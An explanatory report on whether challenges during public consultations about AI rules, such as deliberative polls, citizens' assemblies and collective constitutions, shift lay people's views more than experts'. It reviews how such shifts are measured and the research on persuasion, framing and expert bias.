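# Does challenging questioning change lay views more than expert views when rules for AI are made?

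## What is being asked, and how a difference could be measured

Companies that build AI systems and governments that regulate them sometimes consult the public about how those systems should behave. Organisers often ask for people's views more than once, and in between they may hand out briefings, present opposing arguments and let people question specialists. AI researchers, lawyers and officials also have their views on these rules challenged. The question is whether lay people change their views more than experts do when challenged, and whether those changes make the views more or less useful to the people writing the rules.

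Suppose a bus driver in an online consultation answers that a chatbot should never act human, because people will forget what they are talking to. Another participant objects that some users, such as an old man living alone, give up on a stiff, mechanical chatbot, and that a plain notice at the start would deal with the worry about deceit. The driver thinks it over and now answers that a human manner is acceptable as long as the user knows it's a chatbot. Would an AI researcher who started with the same answer have changed it as much after hearing the same objection? And has the consultation gained anything from the driver's change? Perhaps the driver had never considered that kind of user, or perhaps the driver gave way to a confident speaker and would have done so just as readily if the speaker had argued the opposite.

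"Challenge" here means anything in a consultation that presses people to defend or reconsider a view, such as the objection about the old man or a probing question ("would you say the same of a chatbot that teaches languages?"). "Framing" means the wording, response format, order or perspective organisers use to present a question. If they ask first about chatbots that act human and later about chatbots that act human and tell the user so, the driver could give two different answers without any change of mind. To isolate the effect of the objection, organisers have to ask the same question in the same words before and after it.

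### Three ways of consulting the public

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used it in October 2023 to consult 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. The agenda included the driver's dilemma. People rated one proposal for human-like chatbots "even if the user is not informed" and another for human-like chatbots if the user is informed. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the poll ran. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal, and supplied many of the experts. Participants met by video in groups of ten, according to *Navigating the Future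 of AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the organising lab. A program acted as facilitator, managing the queue of speakers, prompting silent participants to speak and taking each group through the pros and cons. The groups then agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Participants therefore met counterarguments in the briefings, in their groups and from the panels, though the committee had a large say in which arguments and experts they encountered. At the end everyone answered the survey again individually, so changes in their views could be measured.

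The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and write joint recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. A professor from the centre gave the introductory talk on AI, other speakers followed, and facilitators led rounds of group work and voting that reduced eight clusters of issues to five. On the last day the members settled the final wording on a large screen. Experts influence such a process early, while members are still working out what the issues are, and facilitators influence it throughout by deciding how groups report back and when a vote closes a discussion. For these reasons the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for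 Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, call for a neutrally phrased question, skilled facilitation, at least four full days of meetings, and a right for members to question speakers and choose some of them. The Swiss members ended by urging everyone to "avoid humanizing AI", but a joint text like theirs records only the group's final position, not which members changed their views or by how much.

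A collective constitution is a set of written principles for an AI system, drawn from public submissions and votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the researchers produced with the AI company Anthropic. About a thousand American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first statements as examples, removed or reworded unsuitable submissions, and kept those that found support across different clusters of voters. Voters may come across a statement that contradicts an earlier vote, but no one asks them to defend that vote, and the facilitator only moderates. Experts influence the result through the example statements and the editing. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes another exercise without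 group discussion, in which about a thousand people ranked chatbot replies that the company had prepared. Both exercises recorded preferences at one moment, with no earlier answers for comparison.

### Who counts as lay, and who as expert

A lay participant is someone organisers consult as a member of the public, without professional knowledge of the subject. An expert has such knowledge. This distinction is hard to apply to a rule for AI because the rule usually involves several subjects.

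Engineers are the experts on whether developers can reliably train a chatbot to drop its human manner, and psychologists are the experts on whether that manner leads lonely people to withdraw from their friends. But it is a moral question whether it is wrong to let an adult grow attached to a machine when the adult knows what it is and wants to carry on. Years spent training language models give nobody special authority on that question. An AI engineer knows more about the machine than a bus driver does, but has no more practice in weighing autonomy against harm. Moral philosophers have that practice, though philosophers dispute whether it makes their verdicts more reliable. So a study that recruits AI engineers as its experts and then asks them a purely moral question is comparing two lay groups on that question. If the engineers hold firm, their firmness could come from confidence in their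 technical knowledge that has carried over to a moral question.

People labelled lay can have relevant expertise too. A nurse in a random sample knows more than most engineers about what a frightened patient does with a chatbot's advice. Organisers also filter their samples. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because pilot runs without the filter had produced poor data. Their lay participants therefore already had some familiarity with the subject.

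Specialists and residents may also differ in what they think to ask. In the spring of 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County in Washington State drew up recommendations on the county's use of AI. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from Mehr Demokratie, a German association that promotes direct democracy, quotes Al Hleileh, a technology executive who addressed the residents. Hleileh was used to questions about procurement and vendor selection, but the residents wanted to know who answers for a decision that an algorithm has influenced, and whether they would ever learn that an algorithm was involved. This is one speaker's impression, but it fits the point about subjects, since the residents asked about accountability, where a career in government technology gives no obvious advantage.

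### Shift and distortion

A shift is the change in a stated view from before a challenge to after it, minus the change in a comparable group that was not challenged. The term does not imply that changing a view is good or bad. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment on people who reflected with an AI system before a group discussion, likewise treats belief change as neither desirable nor undesirable in itself.

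A distortion is a shift in someone's view that depends on who asked the questions, in what order or for which side, rather than on reasons the person would still endorse later. This definition requires some idea of an undistorted view. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) uses the "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Good deliberation brings people closer to it, but discussion could also take them further away if group pressure makes their views more alike or pushes them towards an extreme, or if some members dominate. Nobody has ever observed a full-consideration attitude, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs.

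One sign is whether participants' views follow the side they heard argued. Organisers can give half the participants the case for human-like chatbots and the other half the case against. Some movement towards the case they heard is reasonable, since one good argument should move a sensible person a little. The more informative comparison comes after each half has also heard the other case. If the two halves then agree on average, the order had no visible effect. If each half still leans towards the case it heard last, the public's answer depends partly on the order the organisers chose.

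Researchers can also ask participants again some weeks later. If people return to their earlier view as soon as the facilitator has gone, they probably changed it out of politeness or fatigue. But whether a change lasts is limited evidence of whether it was well reasoned, because people can hold on to a mistake for years, or forget a good reason and drift back to an old habit of thought.

Another possible measure is knowledge. Chang and colleagues asked participants in Meta's forum five factual questions before and after the event, including what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", and correct answers mostly became more common. This makes learning a more plausible explanation for changed views, but showing that the people who learned were the ones who changed their views would require linking the two for each person. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) comes closer by relating changes of opinion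 to the quality of the arguments in a deliberation. It suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments, though the association varied with how quality was defined. The knowledge test is also biased against experts, because an engineer who already scores five out of five cannot improve, and a change of answer made for an excellent moral reason would look like distortion.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a yardstick for separating beneficial from harmful influence when people talk to chatbots. Influence that resembles the effect of a poll is presumed beneficial, on the grounds that polls favour no political side, that participants gain knowledge, and that people change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. This is a reasonable way to judge chatbots, but it cannot settle the present question,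 which is partly whether polls and assemblies themselves distort lay views.

### The measure

Suppose now that researchers put the same challenge to lay people and to experts. They need four groups: lay people who meet the challenge, lay people who do not, and the same two groups of experts. The groups without the challenge are control groups, comparable people who answer the same questions at the same times. Then

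lay shift = (change among challenged lay people) − (change among lay controls)

expert shift = (change among challenged experts) − (change among expert controls)

differential effect = lay shift − expert shift

In this example with invented numbers, people rate the statement "A chatbot may act human if the user knows it is a machine" from 0 to 10.

| Group (invented figures) | Before | After | Change | Change among controls | Shift |
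|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Experts | 6.5 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The differential effect is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 points. Statisticians call each shift a difference in differences, and the difference between the two shifts a triple difference.

A control group gives an estimate of how much views would have changed without the forum. In Meta's forum, American participants' support for human-like chatbots, provided the user is informed, rose by 0.10 points. Among the American controls, who had no briefings or discussions, it rose by 0.40. The shift relative to the controls was therefore −0.30, which is too small to distinguish from chance but opposite in sign to the raw change. People's answers can change because of the news or because they have answered the question before. News about AI may affect engineers and bus drivers differently, so experts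 and lay people each need their own controls.

What the control group does also matters. Hewitt and colleagues had theirs chat with a chatbot about travel, because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots and simply using one could have changed people's answers. Differences in who takes part can also weaken the comparison. Meta's organisers assigned interested people to either the forum or the control group, but only about 39 per cent of those invited to the forum took part, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing than others to change their minds.

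If half of a group moves up two points and the other half moves down two, the average change is zero even though everyone has moved. The experiment on AI-guided reflection therefore also measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction. On a seven-point scale, this averaged 0.42 after the guided reflection and 0.24 among controls, while the direction of change did not differ between the conditions. In the group discussion that followed, the controls moved more, by 0.70 against 0.55. Measuring only the first stage would have overstated the difference between the groups across the whole exercise.

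Sample size is a harder constraint than any of these, because the differential effect combines the random error of all four groups. If individual changes in the invented example have a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the differential effect is 0.4. The 95 per cent interval around 0.7 then runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero. With only 25 experts in each expert group, the standard error rises to about 0.63. AI experts are few and busy, so a study could easily miss a real difference of this size.

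Even a precisely measured difference of 0.7 would not show whether the questioning had distorted lay views. Lay people may have moved further because they had more to learn, and Lindell notes that studies suggest people with less knowledge change their opinions more. Evidence of distortion has to come from the same design. If a month later the lay shift had shrunk to 0.4 while the experts' stayed at 0.3, most of the difference would have been temporary. If the lay shift had stayed at 1.0 and was the same whichever case people heard first, learning would be the better explanation.

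Few studies put the same challenge to both lay people and AI experts. The 1.0 in the example can come from a study of lay people alone and the 0.3 from a study of experts alone, but subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both studies used the same arguments, questions and scale. Otherwise the comparison is indirect, and the gap may come from differences between the studies rather than between lay people and experts.

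## Why experts and lay people might react differently to challenge

A bus driver and an AI researcher may give the same answer about human-like chatbots, even if the driver has just thought of it and the researcher has defended it for years. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why the two might respond differently to an objection. Most of this work is about voters and political arguments. When it compares people by knowledge, the more knowledgeable group is usually made up of citizens or students who know a lot about politics, so it is only indirect evidence about AI specialists.

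### Opinions that were never settled

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who answer survey questions have no settled opinion on them. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that on a given issue, some people hold firm views and the rest give answers that vary at random. This explanation fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well,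 so some people may really have changed their minds on those.

Converse guessed that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would repeat their answers, but he relied on voting records and did not interview any of them twice. His comparison within the public is more useful, because people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it. By the same logic, a driver whose mother talks to a chatbot every evening may hold a firmer view on AI companionship than an engineer who has never thought about it.

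Random answers alone do not produce a shift, because they vary just as much in the control group and the ups and downs cancel out. Explaining a larger shift among lay people requires a further step, which John Zaller supplied in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put together an answer when asked, mostly from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds. An objection the driver heard five minutes ago is therefore likely to affect the answer a great deal, but much less a month later.

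This explanation would be weaker if unchallenged lay people repeated their answers as reliably as unchallenged experts. If lay people were less consistent, the result would need careful interpretation, because even someone with a firm view can answer a vague question differently each time. Converse replied to that objection that the same questions had worked well enough with people who cared about the issue.

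### Receiving an argument and accepting it

Zaller's book also contains a model of who changes their mind. A person must first receive an argument and then accept it. This division comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who, as Chaiken (1980) explains, separated reception (paying attention and understanding) from yielding to what one has received. In Zaller's version, people who follow politics closely receive more arguments, but they also reject more of them because they see more readily when an argument conflicts with their values. The chance that a person changes their mind is the chance of receiving the argument multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

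The table illustrates this with invented figures for an argument that goes against people's values. The last column is for a case where a forum has raised everyone's chance of receiving the argument to 0.9.

| Awareness | Receives | Accepts if received | Changes | Changes in the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

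In everyday life, moderately informed people can change their views more often than the least informed, who would accept most arguments but take in few of them. A consultation presents the argument to everyone, which removes much of this barrier and makes the least informed the most likely to change. The size of this effect depends on how well they can follow what they hear. If a dense panel discussion raises their chance of taking in the argument only to 0.5, their chance of changing their view is 0.40.

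Well-informed people resist an argument only if it conflicts with their values. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) point out in *The RAS Model* that, under Zaller's theory, highly aware people with no leaning either way should react like everyone else. Many questions about AI rules are too new to have familiar political sides, so an engineer with no stake in human-like chatbots may be as open to persuasion as a lay person.

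Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, which turned on a free trade agreement with the United States. The evidence on reception supported the model, since 65 per cent of the most aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 per cent of the least aware third. The evidence on acceptance did not support it, since among voters who knew the parties' positions, greater awareness did not strengthen the link between their general leanings and their opinion of the agreement. Among those inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware, although the model implied a bigger change among the most aware. They add that the model is hard to refute, because its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and researchers can define both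 after seeing the results. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) stood by the core of the model but conceded that his book had understated the opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape.

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers gave the same newspaper opinion pieces to 3,567 people recruited online and to 2,169 members of what they called the elite, including legislative staff, journalists and people in finance. Each sample had a control group that read nothing. Citing Zaller among others, the researchers predicted smaller effects among the elite, and found them. On average, a piece raised agreement with its author by about 20 percentage points in the public sample and 12 in the elite sample, although the public average includes a piece on climate that the elite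 sample was not shown. The gap varied considerably from piece to piece. A piece about veterans moved the public by 0.65 standard deviations and the elite by 0.15, while a piece about Wall Street moved them by 0.70 and 0.57, which were too close to tell apart.

This is the differential effect defined earlier, measured on policy professionals, though few of them will have been specialists in all the subjects. Both samples were people who happened to be available and willing. The elite readers also spent 25 to 45 seconds less on the articles, so some of their apparent resistance may have come from skimming, which in Zaller's terms is lower reception.

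Coppock and colleagues questioned participants again after ten days and found that about half the original effect remained. They also questioned the public sample after thirty days and found that the effect had hardly shrunk further. They suggest that the part that faded came from having the subject fresh in mind and that the lasting part came from information. If so, Zaller's point about ideas uppermost in the mind explains only some of the change in opinion.

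### How far a reasonable person should move

Suppose that both the driver and the researcher reason without any bias. They may still move by different amounts, because one of them started out less sure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, apply it to a voter judging whether a politician is honest. The voter has a best guess and some uncertainty around it, and new information arrives with an uncertainty of its own. If both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), the revised best guess is a weighted average:

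posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + argument precision × argument value) ÷ (prior precision + argument precision)

The prior mean is a person's guess before the argument, and the posterior mean is their guess after it. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is higher when the person is surer of the guess.

Suppose both groups start at 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the argument supports a value of 8 with a precision of 1. If lay people have a prior precision of 1, they move to (1 × 4 + 1 × 8) ÷ 2 = 6, a shift of 2 points. If experts have a prior precision of 4, they move to (4 × 4 + 1 × 8) ÷ 5 = 4.8, a shift of 0.8 points. Neither group has reasoned badly, so a larger shift among lay people is not in itself a distortion.

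The difference may not last through a whole consultation. If a second independent argument of the same strength also points to 8, lay people move another 0.67 points and experts 0.53. With a third, lay people move 0.33 and experts 0.38, so experts move slightly more. These figures assume that the arguments are independent. Someone who hears the same argument from four members of a discussion group and counts it four times will move too far. Economists have modelled this error, and the political scientist Alexander Coppock discusses it in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) as one way people who follow Bayes' rule can still end up wrong.

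Experts may also be better judges of the argument. If an engineer can check a technical claim and gives it a precision of 4, the engineer's view moves from 4 to 6, the same distance as the view of the lay person who gave it a precision of 1.

The order of arguments makes no difference in this calculation. A lay person who hears one argument pointing to 8 and another of equal strength pointing to 0 ends at 4, whichever comes first. So lay people who lean towards the last speaker in the order test described earlier are not learning in this way. Gerber and Green give another test. People who are equally uncertain beforehand and find the source equally credible should move equally far. Researchers who compare experts with lay people would therefore have to ask how sure each person was before the challenge and how much each trusted the source. Without those answers, they couldn't tell whether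 a difference of 1.2 points came from prior knowledge or from bias.

The theory in its general form is almost impossible to refute. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who takes film of a rocket launch as further proof that NASA faked the moon landing, since NASA would broadcast such film if it wanted people to believe the lie. Under such assumptions about the evidence, even changing one's view in the wrong direction obeys Bayes' rule. Coppock also describes experiments in which participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns and estimated which urn it was. They consistently changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required, so an expert whose view barely changes may also be making a mistake.

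The calculation also fits some parts of an AI rule better than others. Gerber and Green separate factual beliefs from preferences and note that survey answers often mix the two. An argument can change someone's preference, for instance by raising a case the person had overlooked, but there is no agreed true value for the person to move toward.

### Deference and the wish to please

If an AI professor tells a driver that labels on chatbots do little to prevent misunderstanding, the driver has good reason to give the remark more weight than if a neighbour had said it. In the example above, this means raising the precision of the argument. At a precision of 3, the lay person moves from 4 to 7. It becomes a problem if the driver gives as much weight to the professor's opinion that adults should not become attached to machines.

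Chaiken contrasts people who weigh the content of a message with people who use simple rules, such as rules about its source. Judging the content of a technical argument takes knowledge, so lay people have more reason to rely on the speaker's standing. The same applies to an engineer listening to a psychologist talk about loneliness. To test for this deference, researchers can attribute the same argument to a professor for half the participants and to another member of the public for the rest. If lay people change their views by the same amount in both cases, deference is not the cause.

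Participants who wish to please guess what the questioner hopes to hear and say it, whether or not they think the questioner knows better. Researchers call the resulting changes in answers demand effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated well-known experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants, and told some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. They also offered some participants money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, and even then the effect appeared only sometimes. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence across experiments and surveys and also concluded that the likely impact is limited.

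These results make it harder to dismiss changed answers in anonymous online surveys as politeness. They apply less clearly to in-person sessions with a facilitator and a visiting professor. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from small cues researchers give participants in person, and that self-administered surveys remove these cues. Their participants also learned about a hypothesis in the abstract, whereas a member of a citizens' assembly may have to answer a probing question about a personal view in front of others. If lay people changed their views as much when they answered privately as when they answered in front of the questioner, a wish to please would be a less likely explanation.

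### Why experts may move as far, or hold firm for bad reasons

Knowledge also helps people find fault with arguments they dislike. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied motivated reasoning, in which people argue to defend a conclusion they already favour. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, participants rated the strength of four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. Although they were told to set their feelings aside, those who scored in the top third on a political quiz rated arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments, largely finding fault with them. Their attitudes to affirmative action were on average about 27 per cent more extreme after they read the balanced set of arguments. The bottom third showed little or no such bias in most of the tests.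 Taber and Lodge think this was because these students lacked the means and the motivation to defend a position, rather than because they were fairer.

The students had political knowledge but no professional expertise. Gerber and Green describe a study closer to the present question, in which the psychologist Jonathan Koehler asked parapsychologists and critics of parapsychology to assess research on extrasensory perception. Both groups gave lower ratings to studies whose findings contradicted their views. These low ratings need not reflect bias, because a critic with good grounds for thinking telepathy does not exist also has grounds for suspecting a flaw in a study that appears to have found it.

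Other evidence suggests that skill in reasoning does not generally make people more stubborn. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample designed to represent the American population. In the experiments in Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel*, supporters of opposing parties who received the same information changed their views in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. If this holds for experts too, they should accept good objections, even if they change their views less because they were more certain at the start.

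Professional commitment may explain undue firmness better than cleverness does. In one experiment described by Gerber and Green, students who would have to sit a new proficiency exam found the case for it less persuasive than exempt students did. An engineer whose employer sells human-like chatbots has a similar stake, and so does a researcher who has published against them. Being answerable to others can reduce this bias. In another study Gerber and Green describe, people's views on the death penalty predicted how they rated research on it, except among those told that their ratings would be judged against a standard set by a panel of experts. Experts may therefore be more open to objections when they expect competent colleagues to check their reasoning than when they are on stage in front of lay people. In the forecasting tournament discussed later, specialists argue with well-informed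 opponents.

There is less reason to expect experts and lay people to react differently on value questions, where technical expertise carries no special authority. In the Bayesian example, a researcher who is no surer of the answer than the driver should also move from 4 to 6. A researcher who stops at 4.8 is probably overconfident. The next section describes experiments that test whether training in weighing values or rules makes the answers of philosophers and judges more stable.

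Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same person. The table assumes a challenge that contradicts the person's first answer.

| Theory | Lay people | Experts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled opinions | Unsteady answers even without a challenge; recent objections weigh heavily | Steady answers on issues they care about | Lay and expert controls repeat their answers equally reliably |
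| Reception and acceptance | Small shift if they miss the argument, large if they follow it | Small shift if the argument offends their values | Aware people accept unwelcome arguments as readily as others who understood them |
| Bayesian updating | Larger first shift, because they are less sure | Smaller first shift, unless they can verify the argument | The order of arguments affects final views, or equally sure people who trust the source equally move by different amounts |
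| Deference | Shift grows with the speaker's standing | Little shift of this kind within their own field | The same argument works equally well from any speaker |
| Wish to please | Shift follows the questioner's apparent hopes | The same, if they care about the questioner's approval | Private and public answers shift equally |
| Motivated reasoning and professional commitment | Less resistance, for want of counterarguments | Firm or hardened views, especially where their work is at stake | Experts move as far as equally sure lay people |

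## Experiments on wording and framing with both groups

Researchers can test whether experts resist influence better than lay people by giving both groups the same question and randomly varying one detail. Some participants might read that a health programme will save 200 of 600 people, and others that 400 of the 600 will die. If the detail changes the average answer more in one group than in the other, that group is more sensitive to it.

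In most experiments on wording and framing, each participant usually sees one version and is never challenged to reconsider an answer. These experiments are still relevant because every challenge is worded in some way and comes at some point in a conversation. If wording alone affects lay people more than experts, part of any larger shift in lay views is probably distortion caused by the wording.

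### Politicians and the public

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, covers 26 studies in which researchers ran the same randomised experiment on a political elite and on ordinary citizens or another convenient sample. The studies tested 162 treatments, which are the details the researchers varied. The effects on the two groups differed significantly for 39 treatments, or 24 per cent. About eight would differ significantly by chance even if the groups always responded alike, so Kertzer applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among the significant results. This left 19 treatments, or 11.7 per cent. He concluded that elites and the public mostly respond alike.

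The elites in these studies were current and former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar positions. The studies did not select them for technical knowledge. A minister may well end up writing rules for AI, but ministers' reactions to a question about sanctions are only indirect evidence of how engineers would react to one about chatbots.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong in the collection. Twelve of these came from Coppock and colleagues' experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, and tested whether a piece on one subject changed opinions on other subjects. Nobody expected it to, so finding no difference between the groups on those twelve was not evidence that elites and the public are equally persuadable. Guntermann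 and Lenz then combined similar treatments within each study, which left 90 comparisons. After correction, the two groups differed in 21 of them, or 23 per cent, about twice Kertzer's figure.

They also found that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 clearly moved the public and only 30 clearly moved the elites. If people in both groups skim past the sentence that the researchers varied, their answers will look equally stable, but that won't show how either group reacts to the sentence. The effects on the two groups differed for 43 per cent of the treatments that moved the public, 63 per cent of those that moved the elites, and 7 per cent of those that moved neither.

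These higher percentages do not show that elites are steadier. Guntermann and Lenz measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so a treatment that moved only the elites counts as much as one that moved only the public. Selecting the treatments with significant effects also tends to exaggerate the gaps, because some of those effects will have reached significance partly by luck in one of the two samples. Slightly more treatments had a clear effect on the elites than on the public, even though the elite samples were often small, which makes effects harder to detect. Guntermann and Lenz call the numbers too small for strong conclusions.

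One of their breakdowns, directly relevant to framing, separates experiments on well-known psychological biases, where they expected the two groups to react alike, from the rest. Before correction, the groups differed in 5 of the 24 comparisons that involved such a bias, and in 27 of the other 66. This fits the idea that these biases affect most people, whatever their job, while larger gaps appear when the groups differ in knowledge or experience. In one experiment on political violence, for example, members of the public thought voters would reject a candidate who supported it, whereas politicians, if anything, thought it might help the candidate. Curtis Bram also found little difference between local politicians, state legislators and members of the public in five experiments. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

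Kertzer also matched the foreign policy views of American leaders and citizens on 1,504 questions asked between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, 0 none) ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year. Once he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from demographic differences between leaders and citizens. AI researchers are on average more educated than the public, so if they react differently to a question, the reason may be their education rather than their work on AI. Comparing them with equally educated people from other fields would help separate the two explanations.

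### What "no significant difference" can hide

Most studies can recruit only a few experts, so a finding of no significant difference between experts and lay people is often weak evidence that the two groups reacted alike. Readers can easily misread it as showing that they did.

Suppose a study challenges 50 experts and 400 lay people and has control groups of the same sizes. Everyone rates a rule from 0 to 10 before and after, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of the differential effect (the lay shift minus the expert shift) is then

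2.5 × √(1/50 + 1/50 + 1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.53

A gap is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 1.04 points. The researchers will report any smaller gap as "no significant difference".

If lay people's true shift is one point and experts do not shift at all, a study of this size will find a significant difference only about 47 per cent of the time, because chance errors will push the measured gap above 1.04 in some studies and below it in others. If the true gap is 0.7 points, as in the earlier example with invented figures, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The gap would have to be about 1.5 points to give the 80 per cent chance of detection that researchers usually aim for. Few consultations produce shifts that large even in one group.

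Recruiting more lay people would hardly help, because the two expert groups contribute almost nine tenths of the variance. Even with an unlimited number of lay people, the threshold would fall only from 1.04 to 0.98. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.7, the researchers would need 400 experts in each expert group, alongside the 400 lay people already in each lay group. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effect it tests for, so the invented study has a better chance than many real ones.

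Showing that two groups react alike is harder than showing that they differ. Researchers have to set beforehand the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole range of plausible values lies within that limit. If the invented study measured a gap of 0.2 points, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.2. That result would be consistent with lay people shifting about 1.2 points further than experts, but also with experts shifting about 0.8 points further than lay people.

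### Judges and philosophers

Two lines of research have tested people whose training is more relevant to the question than a politician's usually is, and their results conflict.

Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), gave the same legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants decided whether a group that left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. The law did not depend on who the water was for, so anyone judging only by the law should have given the same answer in both versions. In a second problem, about the disclosure of confidential police information, the researchers varied whether the recipients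 supported or opposed abortion.

Members of the public tended to read the law in ways that suited their cultural values, so their answers depended on whom the decision would help. The law students showed this pattern only a little less than the public did, while the judges and lawyers did not show it.

In this report's terms, the public's answers were distorted, since they followed a side rather than a reason people would want to defend in court. The study is some of the clearest evidence that professional training or experience can protect people against distortion. The result for students suggests that experience matters more than a year or two of classes, although students who later become judges may also differ from those who don't. Some judges may also have recognised the test of their impartiality and taken extra care.

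The judges' resistance to bias did not extend beyond legal questions. They were divided along cultural lines on the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, just as the public was. So a judge who reads a statute without bias may be no less biased than the public about whether lonely people should have AI companions.

Moral philosophers have practice with questions about right and wrong. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this practice makes their answers depend less on the order of the questions. They asked participants to judge a series of moral dilemmas online and varied the order. They compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics.

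One pair of dilemmas came from the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In the first, someone can divert a runaway vehicle onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a person into its path. Most people find pushing worse. But people who consider pushing first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first, so they are more likely to rate the two acts alike. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in all three groups, on this problem and on others about harm through inaction and about bad luck.

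The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order in which they had read the dilemmas substantially influenced these answers. Some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit the judgements they had just made. Organisers of consultations on AI often start from particular cases and then ask for a general rule, so a panel of ethicists might write a different rule if they worked through the cases in a different order.

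In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better if they stopped to think instead of answering an online questionnaire quickly. They gave about 500 philosophers and some 900 other academics the trolley problem and a version of the choice between health programmes mentioned at the start, in which people prefer a safe option when they read about lives saved and a gamble when they read about deaths. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew the problem, had held a stable opinion on it beforehand or were specialists in that issue.

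Both studies compared philosophers with other academics, which removes most of the difference in education that is a concern given Kertzer's results. Only the earlier study also compared philosophers with non-academics.

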